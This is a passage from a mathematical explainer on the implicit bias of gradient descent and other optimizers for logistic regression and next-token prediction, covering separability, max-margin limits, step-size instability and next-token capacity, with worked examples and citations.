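The four copies of (1, 0) are in the remainder because a direction with a positive first coordinate gives the minus copy a negative score, and one with a negative first coordinate gives the plus copies negative scores. The direction (0, 1) scores all four at zero and (0.5, 0.5) at 0.5, so (0.5, 0.5) is the separable part. $S$ is the horizontal axis. The same calculation as for "doctor" and "lawyer" gives an offset of (ln 3, 0), and the direction is (0, 1).

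Without the conflict, the point (0.5, 0.5) would make the weights grow along the diagonal, where its margin is 0.71. The conflict stops the first coordinate of the weights from growing, so they grow along the second coordinate instead, where the point's margin is 0.5.

Starting from zero with a constant step size of 1, gradient descent goes through roughly these values:

| Steps | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Probability of plus at (1, 0) | Probability of plus at (0.5, 0.5) |
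|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 6.6 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 11.3 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 20.5 | 0.75 | 0.99998 |

The first coordinate tends to ln 3, or 1.10, but overshoots it because (0.5, 0.5) also pulls on that coordinate. This pull fades like $1/t$, and so does the overshoot, which is about $13/t$. With "doctor" and "lawyer" alone, the error shrank by a constant factor per step. The separable example therefore slows convergence on the conflicting one, though convergence is still much faster than the general bound.

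The second coordinate grows like $2\ln t$, so it increases by about 4.6 for every tenfold increase in steps. After a million steps, the weights still point about 3 degrees from vertical.

**The limiting direction contains no information about the probabilities on the conflicting input.** The direction (0, 1) gives the input (1, 0) a score of zero. If the labels there were split 99 to 1, the direction would be the same and only the offset would change, to (ln 99, 0), giving a probability of 0.99. The offset becomes a vanishing share of the weight vector during training, so dividing the weights by their length, as the max-margin theorems do, removes it in the limit. But all of the loss that remains in the limit, 0.450 nats per example, comes from the conflicting input, and it would be higher without the offset.

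The probability of 0.75 also does not hold at new inputs, even those very close to the conflicting one. At (1, −0.1), the probability of plus is about 0.61 after 1,000 steps and 0.28 after a million, and it tends to zero. Any input with a nonzero second coordinate eventually gets a probability near zero or one.

The offset doesn't always reproduce the label frequencies either. Suppose the data also contain the input (2, 0) once, with the label plus. This input lies in $S$, so it joins the remainder even though it has only one label. The best first coordinate is then 1.29, which makes the probability of plus 0.78 at (1, 0) and 0.93 at (2, 0). The label frequencies are 0.75 and 1, but a single weight can't match both.

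### When a finite optimum exists

Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone studied implicit bias. Minimizing the logistic loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the labels, so the loss has a finite minimum exactly when logistic regression has a maximum-likelihood estimate. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, sorted datasets into three cases. In the table below, the first two columns give their cases and the last two add what Ji and Telgarsky's theorem implies for each. (It assumes that the inputs span the whole space, so no direction scores every example at zero.)

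| Case | Condition | Separable part | What the weights do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | Some direction gives every example a positive score | All the data | Grow in the max-margin direction |
| Quasi-complete separation | No direction does that, but some direction gives no example a negative score | Some of the data | Follow a ray with an offset |
| Overlap | Every direction gives some example a negative score | Empty | Converge to a finite optimum |

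A finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists only when the data overlap. The two-dimensional example above is quasi-completely separated, so it has no finite estimate, even though the probability at (1, 0) has a limit.

Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood inference in exponential families and directions of recession*, treats such an estimate as having gone to infinity in a direction called a generic direction of recession. In Ji and Telgarsky's setting, every direction that gives positive scores to the separable part and zero to the remainder leads to the same limiting probabilities on the training inputs. The preference for the largest margin therefore affects only predictions for new inputs.

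Linear programming can check which case applies. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, maximize the sum of the scores while keeping every score nonnegative and every weight between −1 and 1. If the maximum is above zero, the data are at least quasi-completely separated. Maximizing the score of one example at a time under the same constraints would carry out Ji and Telgarsky's greedy construction.

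A finite optimum can depend on very few observations. *Measuring overlap in binary regression* defines the overlap of a dataset as the number of observations one would have to remove to reach complete or quasi-complete separation, and reports that this number is often quite small. The overlap is one for "doctor" and "lawyer", because deleting the single "lawyer" makes the logit gap grow forever instead of settling at ln 3.

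### How many features separate one-label data

We can't tell from the three cases alone which one a new dataset will fall into. This matters for text because most long contexts are one-hot, so whether a model can separate them depends on how many features it has and how predictable the labels are.

The oldest result, which Cover published in 1965, concerns labels that are pure coin tosses. Suppose there are $n$ examples with $p$ features each, the inputs are in general position (no accidental alignments), and plus and minus are equally likely whatever the input. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, gives the exact probability that a classifier without an intercept can separate them:

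$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

This is the chance of getting fewer than $p$ heads in $n-1$ fair tosses. With 100 examples, it is about 2% for 40 features, exactly 50% for 50 and about 98% for 60. As $n$ grows, the change becomes a sharp threshold at $p/n = 1/2$. In the log of coin tosses from the previous section, giving each toss its own weight makes $p = n$, well above what separation requires. With random features instead, a model would need about 500 features to separate 1,000 tosses.

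Candès and Sur extended this to labels that depend on the inputs. They assumed Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model, and found that the threshold for $p/n$ is

$$h = \min_{t_0,\,t_1}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(t_0 Y + t_1 Y X - Z,\ 0\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $X$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables, and $Y$ is a label whose probability depends on $X$ as strongly as the real labels depend on their inputs. The data are almost certainly separable above $h$ and almost certainly overlap below it. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the quantity inside the maximum is symmetric around zero, so its expected squared positive part is half of $1 + t_0^2 + t_1^2$, and the minimum is one half, which is Cover's result.

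The threshold falls as the labels become more predictable, and goes to zero as the signal becomes infinitely strong. It is 0.255 when 90% of the labels are plus regardless of the input. Candès and Sur simulated this case with 4,000 examples and 50 repetitions per setting. Every dataset with fewer than 960 features had a finite estimate, and none with more than 1,120 did. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (Tang and Ye, 2019) later showed that a similar threshold exists for a wider range of two-label models and for elliptical input distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

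Kuchelmeister also reviews a bound by Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser that doesn't need Gaussian inputs. If every linear classifier gets a new example wrong with probability at least $3p/n$, the chance that a sample of $n$ independent examples with $p$ features is separable is below $2^{-p}$. For example, with 100 features and an error rate of at least 25%, 1,200 examples are enough to bring this chance below $10^{-30}$.

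These results are only a rough guide to text, which has many possible tokens and contexts that are far from independent Gaussian vectors, and to deep networks, which learn their own features. Still, the results show that one-hot contexts alone don't make a sample separable. A linear classifier with a few thousand fixed features and billions of noisy two-way choices would be well inside the overlap region, even if no input occurred twice.

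In Candès and Sur's setting, quasi-complete separation has probability zero because continuous random inputs never line up exactly. Text, by contrast, consists of discrete tokens, and short contexts recur exactly, so the mixed case is much more natural for text than for Gaussian data.

### Why the step size matters more when labels conflict

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) proves that on separable data, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction with any constant step size, given a mild condition on the examples nearest the decision boundary. The loss may go up and down at first, but it eventually shrinks like $1/t$. The loss surface gets flatter as the weights grow, so any fixed step eventually becomes small enough for the curvature.

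This depends on the logistic loss, which bounds each example's contribution to the gradient. Wu and colleagues constructed a separable dataset of two examples on which gradient descent with the exponential loss makes the weights jump from side to side at every step while the loss goes to infinity.

If the data overlap, the loss has its minimum at finite weights, where its largest curvature is a fixed value $\lambda$. If the step size is above $2/\lambda$, an update near the minimum can overshoot it and land farther away than it started, so the weights can't settle there. For "doctor" and "lawyer", the curvature at the minimum is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$, so the step-size limit is about 10.7. With a step size of 12, the logit gap eventually alternates between about 0.40 and 2.22. The probability of "doctor" then alternates between 0.60 and 0.90 instead of settling at 0.75, though that is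 its average over the cycle because the two updates cancel.

Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, found the same pattern on real datasets. With step sizes just above $2/\lambda$, the weights alternated between two points. Increasing the step size further led to longer cycles and finally to chaos.

Staying below $2/\lambda$ guarantees convergence only from a starting point near the minimum. With a single weight, Meng and colleagues proved that steps up to $1/\lambda$ converge from anywhere. For any step between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, expressed as a multiple of $1/\lambda$, they could construct a dataset on which some starting points lead to a permanent cycle. With two or more weights, such datasets exist for every multiple below 2, however small. (Classical theory does guarantee convergence for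 steps below $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature anywhere on the loss surface, but this can be a much stricter limit.)

Their cycles depend on outliers. In one example, 250 inputs equal 1, 200 equal −1 and 15 equal 70, all labeled plus. While the weight is positive, the 15 large inputs have huge scores and contribute almost no gradient. When a step overshoots and makes the weight negative, all 15 are badly misclassified. Their combined gradient moves the weight far in the positive direction, and it starts approaching the minimum again. The cycle takes seven steps. On the real datasets, whose features all lay between −1 and 1, the team saw no clear cycles at step sizes below $2/\lambda$.

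A follow-up paper, *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025), asked whether cycles disappear if all inputs have the same length. With one weight they do, so every step size below 10.7 works for "doctor" and "lawyer" from any starting point. With two weights, equal length isn't enough. The counterexample has 809 inputs of length one, all labelled plus: 800 copies of (1, 0), one of (−1, 0), and four each of (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96). At a step size of about $1.88/\lambda$, gradient descent can end up alternating between two points forever.

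Nearly all of this dataset's inputs are identical. By contrast, for inputs spread evenly over the sphere, Meng and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the expected loss converges from any starting point for every step size below $2/\lambda$, provided the minimum is finite. It is still unknown whether a large finite sample from the sphere behaves the same way.

On partly separable data, the conflicting examples should limit the step size, because the curvature from the separable examples shrinks as their scores grow. In the two-dimensional example above, the remaining curvature is 0.15, so steps above about 13.3 would keep the first coordinate from converging to ln 3. Ji and Telgarsky avoid this by assuming steps of at most 1.

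## The margin that survives in next-token prediction

Ji and Telgarsky's theorem covers data with two labels. A language model predicts one of thousands of tokens, most of which never follow a given context in the sample. Thrampoulidis analyzed gradient descent in this setting when only the model's last layer is trained. As in the two-label case, one part of the weights converges and another grows without bound. The first part reproduces the frequencies of the tokens that followed each context, and the second separates those tokens from the ones that never did.

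### The loss over distinct contexts

In this model, each context has an embedding, a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers that the earlier layers of a network would compute. The last layer has a weight vector $w_z$ for every token $z$, and the token's logit is $w_z \cdot h$. The weight vectors of all $V$ tokens form a matrix $W$. Training changes only $W$, not the embeddings, so the loss is convex in $W$.

A sample of $n$ positions contains $m \le n$ distinct contexts. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of positions at which context $j$ occurs, and let $\hat p_j(z)$ be the share of its occurrences that token $z$ follows. The support $\mathcal{S}_j$ contains the tokens for which this share is above zero. Grouping identical contexts turns the average loss into

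$$\mathrm{CE}(W) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}_j} \hat p_j(z)\, \log q_W(z \mid j)$$

Tokens outside the support drop out of the sum because their frequency is zero. They still affect the loss, because their logits appear in the softmax denominator and take probability away from the tokens that did occur. (This version predicts one token after contexts of a fixed length. Treating every prefix of a text as its own context gives the same formula for training on whole sequences.)

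### Compatibility and separability

The loss equals the entropy floor only if the model's probabilities equal the frequencies after every context. For tokens in the support, this determines the differences between their logits. The sample is NTP-compatible if some matrix $W^{p}$, with rows $w^{p}_z$, gets all of these differences right:

$$(w^{p}_z - w^{p}_{z'}) \cdot h_j = \log\frac{\hat p_j(z)}{\hat p_j(z')} \quad \text{for all } z, z' \in \mathcal{S}_j \text{ and all } j$$

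Tokens outside the support need a probability of zero. Softmax can approach zero only if their logits fall without limit relative to the others. The sample is NTP-separable if some matrix $W^{d}$ gives a direction in which this happens:

$$(w^{d}_z - w^{d}_{z'}) \cdot h_j = 0 \quad \text{for } z, z' \in \mathcal{S}_j$$

$$(w^{d}_z - w^{d}_v) \cdot h_j \ge 1 \quad \text{for } z \in \mathcal{S}_j,\ v \notin \mathcal{S}_j$$

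The 1 is a convention, since scaling up $W^{d}$ turns any positive gap into a gap of at least 1. The equality matters more because the weights grow along $W^{d}$ without bound. If $W^{d}$ raised "doctor" even slightly above "lawyer" after a context that both follow, the probability of "lawyer" would go to zero.

If both conditions hold, the loss at the weights $W^{p} + R\,W^{d}$ approaches the floor as $R$ grows. The logit differences within each support are correct for every $R$, and the $R\,W^{d}$ term lowers each unseen token's logit by at least $R$ relative to the logits in the support. Thrampoulidis shows that the loss exceeds the floor by at most $Ce^{-R}$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $R$. No finite weights reach the floor if any context has a token outside its support, because softmax gives that token a probability above zero.

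Both conditions are also necessary. Suppose a sequence of weights brings the loss to the floor. The logit differences within each support converge to the log-odds. The differences that a linear model can produce form a closed subspace, so some finite $W^{p}$ produces the limiting values exactly. After subtracting $W^{p}$ from the sequence, the differences within each support shrink to zero, while the gaps between seen and unseen tokens grow without limit. Adding a vanishingly small correction to each matrix makes the within-support differences exactly zero, and any corrected matrix far enough along the sequence satisfies the separability condition.

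Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the embeddings have one dimension and the vocabulary is "doctor", "lawyer" and "run". After a context with embedding 1, "doctor" occurs three times and "lawyer" once.

- A second context has embedding 2, and "doctor" and "lawyer" follow it equally often. The first context requires a gap of ln 3 between the two words. The second context then gets a gap of 2 ln 3, or odds of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The sample is separable, because one direction lowers "run" after both contexts, but it isn't compatible.
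- A second context has embedding 2, and only "run" follows it. Compatibility requires nothing of a one-hot context, so the sample is compatible. But the first context needs the weight of "run" to be below that of "doctor", and the second needs it to be above, so the sample isn't separable. An embedding of −1 for the second context would fix this.

When every context is one-hot, compatibility holds trivially, and separability is the ordinary multiclass condition in Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

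### The subspace and the support vector machine

The logit differences within the supports depend only on the component of $W$ in the subspace

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{span}\big\{(e_z - e_{z'})\,h_j^{\top} : z, z' \in \mathcal{S}_j,\ j = 1, \dots, m\big\}$$

where $e_z$ is the vector with a 1 in the position of token $z$ and zeros elsewhere. It corresponds to the span $S$ in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. If the sample is compatible, exactly one matrix in $\mathcal{F}$ reproduces all the log-odds. Call it $W^{\star}$. The equality in the separability condition means that $W^{d}$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal{F}$, so growth along $W^{d}$ leaves the log-odds alone.

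Many directions usually satisfy the separability condition. The NTP support vector machine selects the shortest matrix that does:

$$W^{\mathrm{mm}} = \arg\min_W \|W\| \quad \text{such that } W \text{ satisfies both parts of the separability condition}$$

The length $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The direction of $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ also has the largest margin among all directions orthogonal to $\mathcal{F}$. The margin is now the smallest amount, across all contexts, by which the logit of a seen token exceeds that of an unseen one.

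### The theorem and its proof

Thrampoulidis proved that if the sample is compatible and separable, gradient descent with a small enough constant step size has two limits, whatever its starting point. Writing $W_k$ for the weights after $k$ steps and $P_{\mathcal{F}}$ for the projection onto $\mathcal{F}$,

$$P_{\mathcal{F}}(W_k) \to W^{\star}, \qquad \frac{W_k}{\|W_k\|} \to \frac{W^{\mathrm{mm}}}{\|W^{\mathrm{mm}}\|}$$

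The lowest-loss weights within a given length limit behave in the same way as the limit increases.

For the finite part, the proof uses a reduced loss that leaves unseen tokens out of every softmax denominator. This loss depends only on the component of the weights in $\mathcal{F}$ and reaches its minimum, the entropy floor, only at $W^{\star}$. Because the full loss is convex, gradient descent brings it down to the floor. The reduced loss lies between the floor and the full loss, so it also converges to the floor, and the component in $\mathcal{F}$ must converge to $W^{\star}$. The argument requires only that the full loss converge to the floor, so any optimizer that achieves this ends up with the same log-odds, and the choice of optimizer can affect only the rest of the weights.

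For the growing part, the proof compares $W_k$ with a reference point, which Thrampoulidis calls a "genie" point. It has the same component in $\mathcal{F}$ as $W_k$. Outside $\mathcal{F}$, it points exactly along the max-margin direction and is longer than $W_k$ by a small factor $1+\alpha$. Once the weights are long enough, the reference point has a loss no higher than that of $W_k$, for one of two reasons:

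- If $W_k$ already points almost along the max-margin direction outside $\mathcal{F}$, the extra length more than makes up for the small difference in direction.
- If it doesn't, rescale its component outside $\mathcal{F}$ to the length of $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$. The support vector machine problem has only one solution, so some unseen token must come closer than 1 to a seen one, say within $1-\delta$. If the actual component is $R$ times as long, this token adds a term of order $e^{-R(1-\delta)}$ to the loss. At the reference point, all the unseen tokens together add at most a term of order $e^{-R(1+\alpha)}$, which is smaller for large $R$.

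Because the loss is convex, the gradient step has a non-negative component toward any reference point whose loss is no higher than the current loss. Each step therefore increases the weights' component along the max-margin direction by at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ times the increase in their norm outside $\mathcal{F}$, up to terms with a bounded sum. The weights grow without limit, so early steps lose their influence, and the cosine of the angle between $W_k$ and $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ eventually exceeds any number below $1/(1+\alpha)$. Since $\alpha$ can be as small as we like, the cosine tends to 1.

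### One context and three tokens

The smallest example adds the word "run" to the vocabulary of the earlier "doctor" and "lawyer" sample. "Doctor" occurs three times, "lawyer" once and "run" never. There is one context, and its embedding is the number 1, so the three weights are also the logits.

The subspace $\mathcal{F}$ contains the multiples of (1, −1, 0). The log-odds of "doctor" against "lawyer" are ln 3, so the finite part is (0.549, −0.549, 0). The separability condition requires equal weights for "doctor" and "lawyer" and a weight at least 1 lower for "run". The shortest such vector is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). With the finite part in place and $R$ times the diverging direction added, the excess over the floor of 0.562 nats is

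$$\log\!\Big(1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{4}\,e^{-R}\Big) \approx 0.433\,e^{-R}$$

This is about 0.003 nats at $R = 5$ and 0.00002 at $R = 10$. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, gradient descent goes through roughly these values:

| Steps | Logit gap, "doctor" minus "lawyer" | $R$ | Probability of "run" | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 2.0 | 0.054 | 27° |
| 100 | 1.11 | 4.2 | 0.0065 | 13° |
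| 1,000 | 1.10 | 6.5 | 0.0007 | 8° |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 13.4 | 0.0000007 | 4° |

The probability of "run" after $t$ steps is about $2/(3t)$, and $R$ grows like $\ln t$. The gap between "doctor" and "lawyer" is within 1% of its limit after 100 steps. The finite part stays constant, but after a million steps it is still a large enough share of the weight vector to leave the direction 4 degrees off.

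### The synthetic experiment

Thrampoulidis tested the theorem on artificial data with 5,000 training sequences, 50 distinct contexts and a vocabulary of 10 tokens. Each context had a random 60-dimensional embedding and six possible next tokens with random frequencies. The entropy floor was about 1.445 nats. The weight matrix has 600 entries, compatibility imposes 250 independent equations, and the support vector machine adds 200 inequalities for the unseen tokens.

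After 10,000 steps of gradient descent, the results matched the theorem. The loss had converged to the floor, and the weights were still growing. Their direction had aligned with $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$, and their component in $\mathcal{F}$ had converged to $W^{\star}$. Thrampoulidis also measured the alignment after subtracting $W^{\star}$ from the weights, which removes the finite part that slows their turn toward $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ in the table above.

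The experiment confirms the theorem in a setting where its assumptions hold by construction. With more dimensions than contexts, random embeddings almost always make a sample both compatible and separable, so the experiment isn't evidence that real text meets these two conditions.

### What the margin separates

**The surviving margin separates tokens that occurred after a context from tokens that did not, regardless of how often they occurred.** If the counts in the three-token example were 1, 3 and 0, or 99, 1 and 0, the diverging direction would still be (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), and only the finite part would change. A token that followed a context once in a million occurrences therefore has the same margin over the unseen tokens as the most frequent token does.

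Thrampoulidis illustrates the resulting geometry with a small example that has three contexts with embeddings in the plane, five tokens, and three possible next tokens per context. One token follows only one context, and its weight vector in $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ points in almost the same direction as that context's embedding. Each of the other four tokens follows two contexts, and its weight vector lies between their embeddings. The vector is longer when the angle between those embeddings is wider.

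If two tokens follow exactly the same contexts, their vectors in $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ are identical even if their frequencies differ, and only $W^{\star}$ distinguishes them. The vectors are identical because swapping the two tokens leaves the support vector machine problem unchanged, and that problem has only one solution.

The gap between "doctor" and "lawyer" stops at ln 3, while the gaps between these two words and "run" keep growing. This contradicts *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, which claims that cross-entropy pushes the two most likely tokens as far apart as possible. That claim is true only for one-hot contexts, where only one next token appears in the data.

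The formal margin in the same paper is a different quantity, which compares the token that actually came next at each position with the most likely alternative. For a calibrated model of the "doctor" and "lawyer" sample, this margin is ln 3 at three quarters of the positions and −ln 3 at the rest. The paper's margin loss is the share of positions where the margin is below a threshold. With a threshold of 2, a calibrated model fails at every position. A model with a gap of 3 fails at only a quarter of them, although its cross-entropy is 0.236 nats higher. Minimizing cross-entropy and minimizing this margin loss can lead to different models. The paper's generalization bounds still hold, because they apply to a trained model regardless of which solutions its training favored.

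### How far the result reaches

The most important restriction is that the embeddings are fixed. In a real language model, they change throughout training, and the loss is no longer convex in all the weights jointly. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) lets training choose the embedding of each context freely. No finite logits reach the floor there either, though the model can approach it under suitable conditions. Compatibility and separability are each easy to meet in that setting, but meeting both is harder when the logits come from embeddings of limited dimension. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarizes another finding from this line of work, that the part of the logits that depends only on which tokens can follow comes to dominate as training continues. This agrees with the fixed-embedding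 theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the sample is compatible and separable. Thrampoulidis shows that this holds if the embeddings are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. The last layer can then produce any table of logits, including one with the right log-odds and one that separates seen from unseen tokens. Real corpora are far from meeting this condition. Embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions, while a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens has billions of distinct contexts. The condition isn't necessary, as the example with three contexts in the plane shows, and the exact threshold is an open problem. The next section discusses how many parameters a model needs to reach the floor and what happens if it has too few.

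The result is also asymptotic and gives no rate for either limit. In the three-token example, the direction converges very slowly. In practice, the finite part and the current size of the gaps to unseen tokens describe a trained model better than the limiting direction does.

The theorem covers gradient descent on the whole sample. Thrampoulidis expects the direction to be the same with random mini-batches but notes that the contents of a batch matter. If each step draws a distinct context along with all its next-token frequencies, the gradient for that context shrinks to zero as the model approaches the floor. Ordinary training draws single occurrences instead. Even when the model is calibrated, each "doctor" contributes a gradient of size 0.25 that raises the logit gap, and each "lawyer" contributes one of size 0.75 that lowers it. These gradients cancel only on average, so with a constant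 step size the finite part should keep fluctuating around $W^{\star}$.

A more basic problem is that a count of zero may be an accident of sampling. Suppose "run" has a true probability of 1% after the context. If the context occurs four times in the training data, there is a 96% chance that "run" never follows it, and gradient descent will then push the probability of "run" toward zero. On new text, each tenfold increase in training steps adds about 0.023 nats to the loss, without limit. Older language models based on counts used smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen tokens. Gradient descent has the opposite effect in the long run. In the Pile counts from an earlier section, when the longest matching sequence had only one continuation in the corpus, new text continued differently a quarter of the time, which suggests that accidental zeros are common.

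A single occurrence of a token can change the limit. If the counts are 3,000, 1,000 and 1, every token is in the support, so the optimum is finite and there is no margin to maximize. The probability of "run", the token that occurs once, converges to 0.00025. If "run" never occurs, its probability goes to zero, but gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes about 2,700 steps to bring it down to 0.00025. The two samples therefore produce similar models for a long time, even though their limits differ, and stopping early acts as a crude form of smoothing.

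### Margins under other optimizers

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. The proof above shows that any optimizer that brings the loss to the floor finds the same log-odds, but optimizers other than gradient descent may lower the probabilities of unseen tokens along a different direction. The known results on that direction concern linear classifiers on fully separable data, where each example has one label.

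The margin there depends on how we measure the size of the weight matrix. So far we have used its length, the Euclidean norm. The max-norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

| Optimizer | Margin it maximizes on separable data |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean |
| Sign descent | Max-norm |
| Adam on the full sample, no stability constant | Max-norm |
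| Adam on the full sample, small positive stability constant | Nearly max-norm at first, Euclidean much later |
| Adam with one example per step | Depends on the data |
| Muon, exact version | Spectral |
| Muon, practical version | Euclidean |

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount at each step, using only the sign of its gradient. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so its updates resemble those of sign descent. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that both methods maximize the max-norm margin when training minimizes multiclass cross-entropy with shrinking step sizes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall in the margin shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ for sign descent and $t^{-1/3}$ for Adam, both much faster than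 the $1/\log t$ rate of gradient descent.

In practice, Adam adds a small stability constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, by default $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch. While the gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, the updates behave like sign descent. On separable data the gradients eventually become much smaller than $\epsilon$, and the updates become proportional to the gradient. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) calculated that, with step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, this change happens after on the order of $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$ steps. The classifier still has a nearly maximal max-norm margin at that point. Getting close to the maximum Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$, because the weight vector is already long and small updates barely change its direction.

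Batch size also affects which margin Adam favors. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier, even though full-batch Adam favors the max-norm margin. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its max-norm bias in both cases.

Muon is an optimizer for weight matrices that many developers use for language models. Its exact version keeps the directions in which the gradient matrix acts but makes its strength equal in all of them. Without momentum, exact Muon is spectral descent, for which Fan and colleagues' result gives the spectral margin. The practical version divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant, then approximates the exact operation with five rounds of a polynomial formula. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026),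 in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that these shortcuts change the limit to the Euclidean margin. For very small gradients, the polynomial is almost a straight line, so the update is a multiple of the gradient plus an error. The errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path. With Muon's default constants, no momentum, the logistic loss and inputs of length one, the theorem requires a step size below one billionth.

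When Thrampoulidis trained with Adam on conflicting data, the weights lined up with the Euclidean direction $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$, slightly faster than they did under gradient descent with normalized steps. This seems to conflict with the max-norm results, but it doesn't show which margin Adam tends to maximize. Thrampoulidis measured alignment only with the Euclidean solution, which may be close to the max-norm solution for random embeddings, and the stability constant may also have affected the result.

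The max-norm theorem doesn't carry over to conflicting data unchanged, as sign descent on the three-token example shows. Suppose the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The logit of "run" falls at every step. Once its probability is tiny, the logit of "doctor" falls and that of "lawyer" rises whenever their gap is above ln 3, and the reverse happens whenever the gap is below ln 3. Both logits therefore stay bounded, and the weights turn toward (0, 0, −1). With the largest entry fixed at 1, this direction has a margin of 1, but (1, 1, −1) has a margin of 2. So sign descent doesn't maximize the max-norm margin here. (The predictions don't suffer in this example, because (0, 0, −1) and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) differ only by a constant added to every logit.)

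Conflicts could also change the role of Adam's stability constant. On separable data, the gradient of every example goes to zero along with the loss, so it eventually falls below the constant. Individual occurrences of a conflicting context keep producing gradients far above $10^{-8}$, however long training lasts. With small batches, the weights involved may therefore never enter the late Euclidean phase. In 2025, Fan and colleagues listed non-separable data and data with several labels per input as future work, and the 2026 analyses of Adam and Muon above still assume separable data.

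## What training converges to when the entropy floor is out of reach

Thrampoulidis's theorem covers models that can match the sample's frequencies after every context. Real language models can't do this for their pretraining text, because the text contains more information than their weights can hold. Training instead moves a model toward the closest distribution it can express. That distribution depends mainly on how often each token follows each context, not on margins.

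### Counting contexts

A next-token distribution over $V$ tokens contains $V-1$ free numbers, because the probabilities sum to one. To match $m$ unrelated distributions, a model has to get $m(V-1)$ numbers right, so it should need about that many parameters. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, made this precise. They define a model's capacity as the largest $m$ for which some setting of the weights reproduces any $m$ distributions without zeros after any $m$ distinct contexts. For a model with $N$ parameters whose probabilities vary smoothly with them,

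$$\text{capacity} \;\le\; \frac{N}{V-1}$$

The proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that a smooth map from $N$ dimensions into a space with more dimensions covers zero volume in that space. A model with too few parameters therefore cannot represent almost every combination of distributions.

Zero volume alone doesn't keep the loss away from the floor, because a set of zero volume can still come arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the number line. Madden and colleagues ruled out this possibility for models built from common functions such as tanh and GELU. If such a model can bring the loss arbitrarily close to the floor on every corpus with a given number of distinct contexts, that number is at most about $2N/(V-1) + 2$. The factor of two arises because a corpus that contains a long context also contains its shorter prefixes, which count as contexts too.

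For example, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124,439,808 parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model's capacity is at most 2,476 contexts, and there is a corpus with about 5,000 distinct contexts whose entropy floor the model can't approach.

A transformer with a single layer comes within a constant factor of the upper bound. Madden and colleagues proved that its capacity is at least the number of hidden units in its feed-forward layer, and their construction has three steps:

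1. For almost any choice of token and position embeddings, attention turns each distinct context into a different nonzero number. One embedding dimension is enough.
2. The hidden layer turns these numbers into linearly independent vectors, provided it has at least as many units as there are contexts.
3. The output weights then solve a system of linear equations for the required logits.

Each hidden unit has $V$ output weights, and these usually make up most of the parameters in such a model. The model therefore uses about $V$ parameters per context, consistent with the upper bound.

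The construction doesn't show that training finds such weights, so Madden and colleagues tested this on TinyStories. They made datasets of 100 to 1,000 stories, each cut to ten tokens, which gave 377 to 2,637 distinct contexts. On each dataset they trained eight small transformers, with 4 to 512 hidden units, for 50,000 full-batch steps of Adam without weight decay. The number of parameters a model needed to get within 1% of the floor grew roughly in proportion to the number of contexts. At this small scale, training seems to reach the floor almost as soon as the model has enough parameters.

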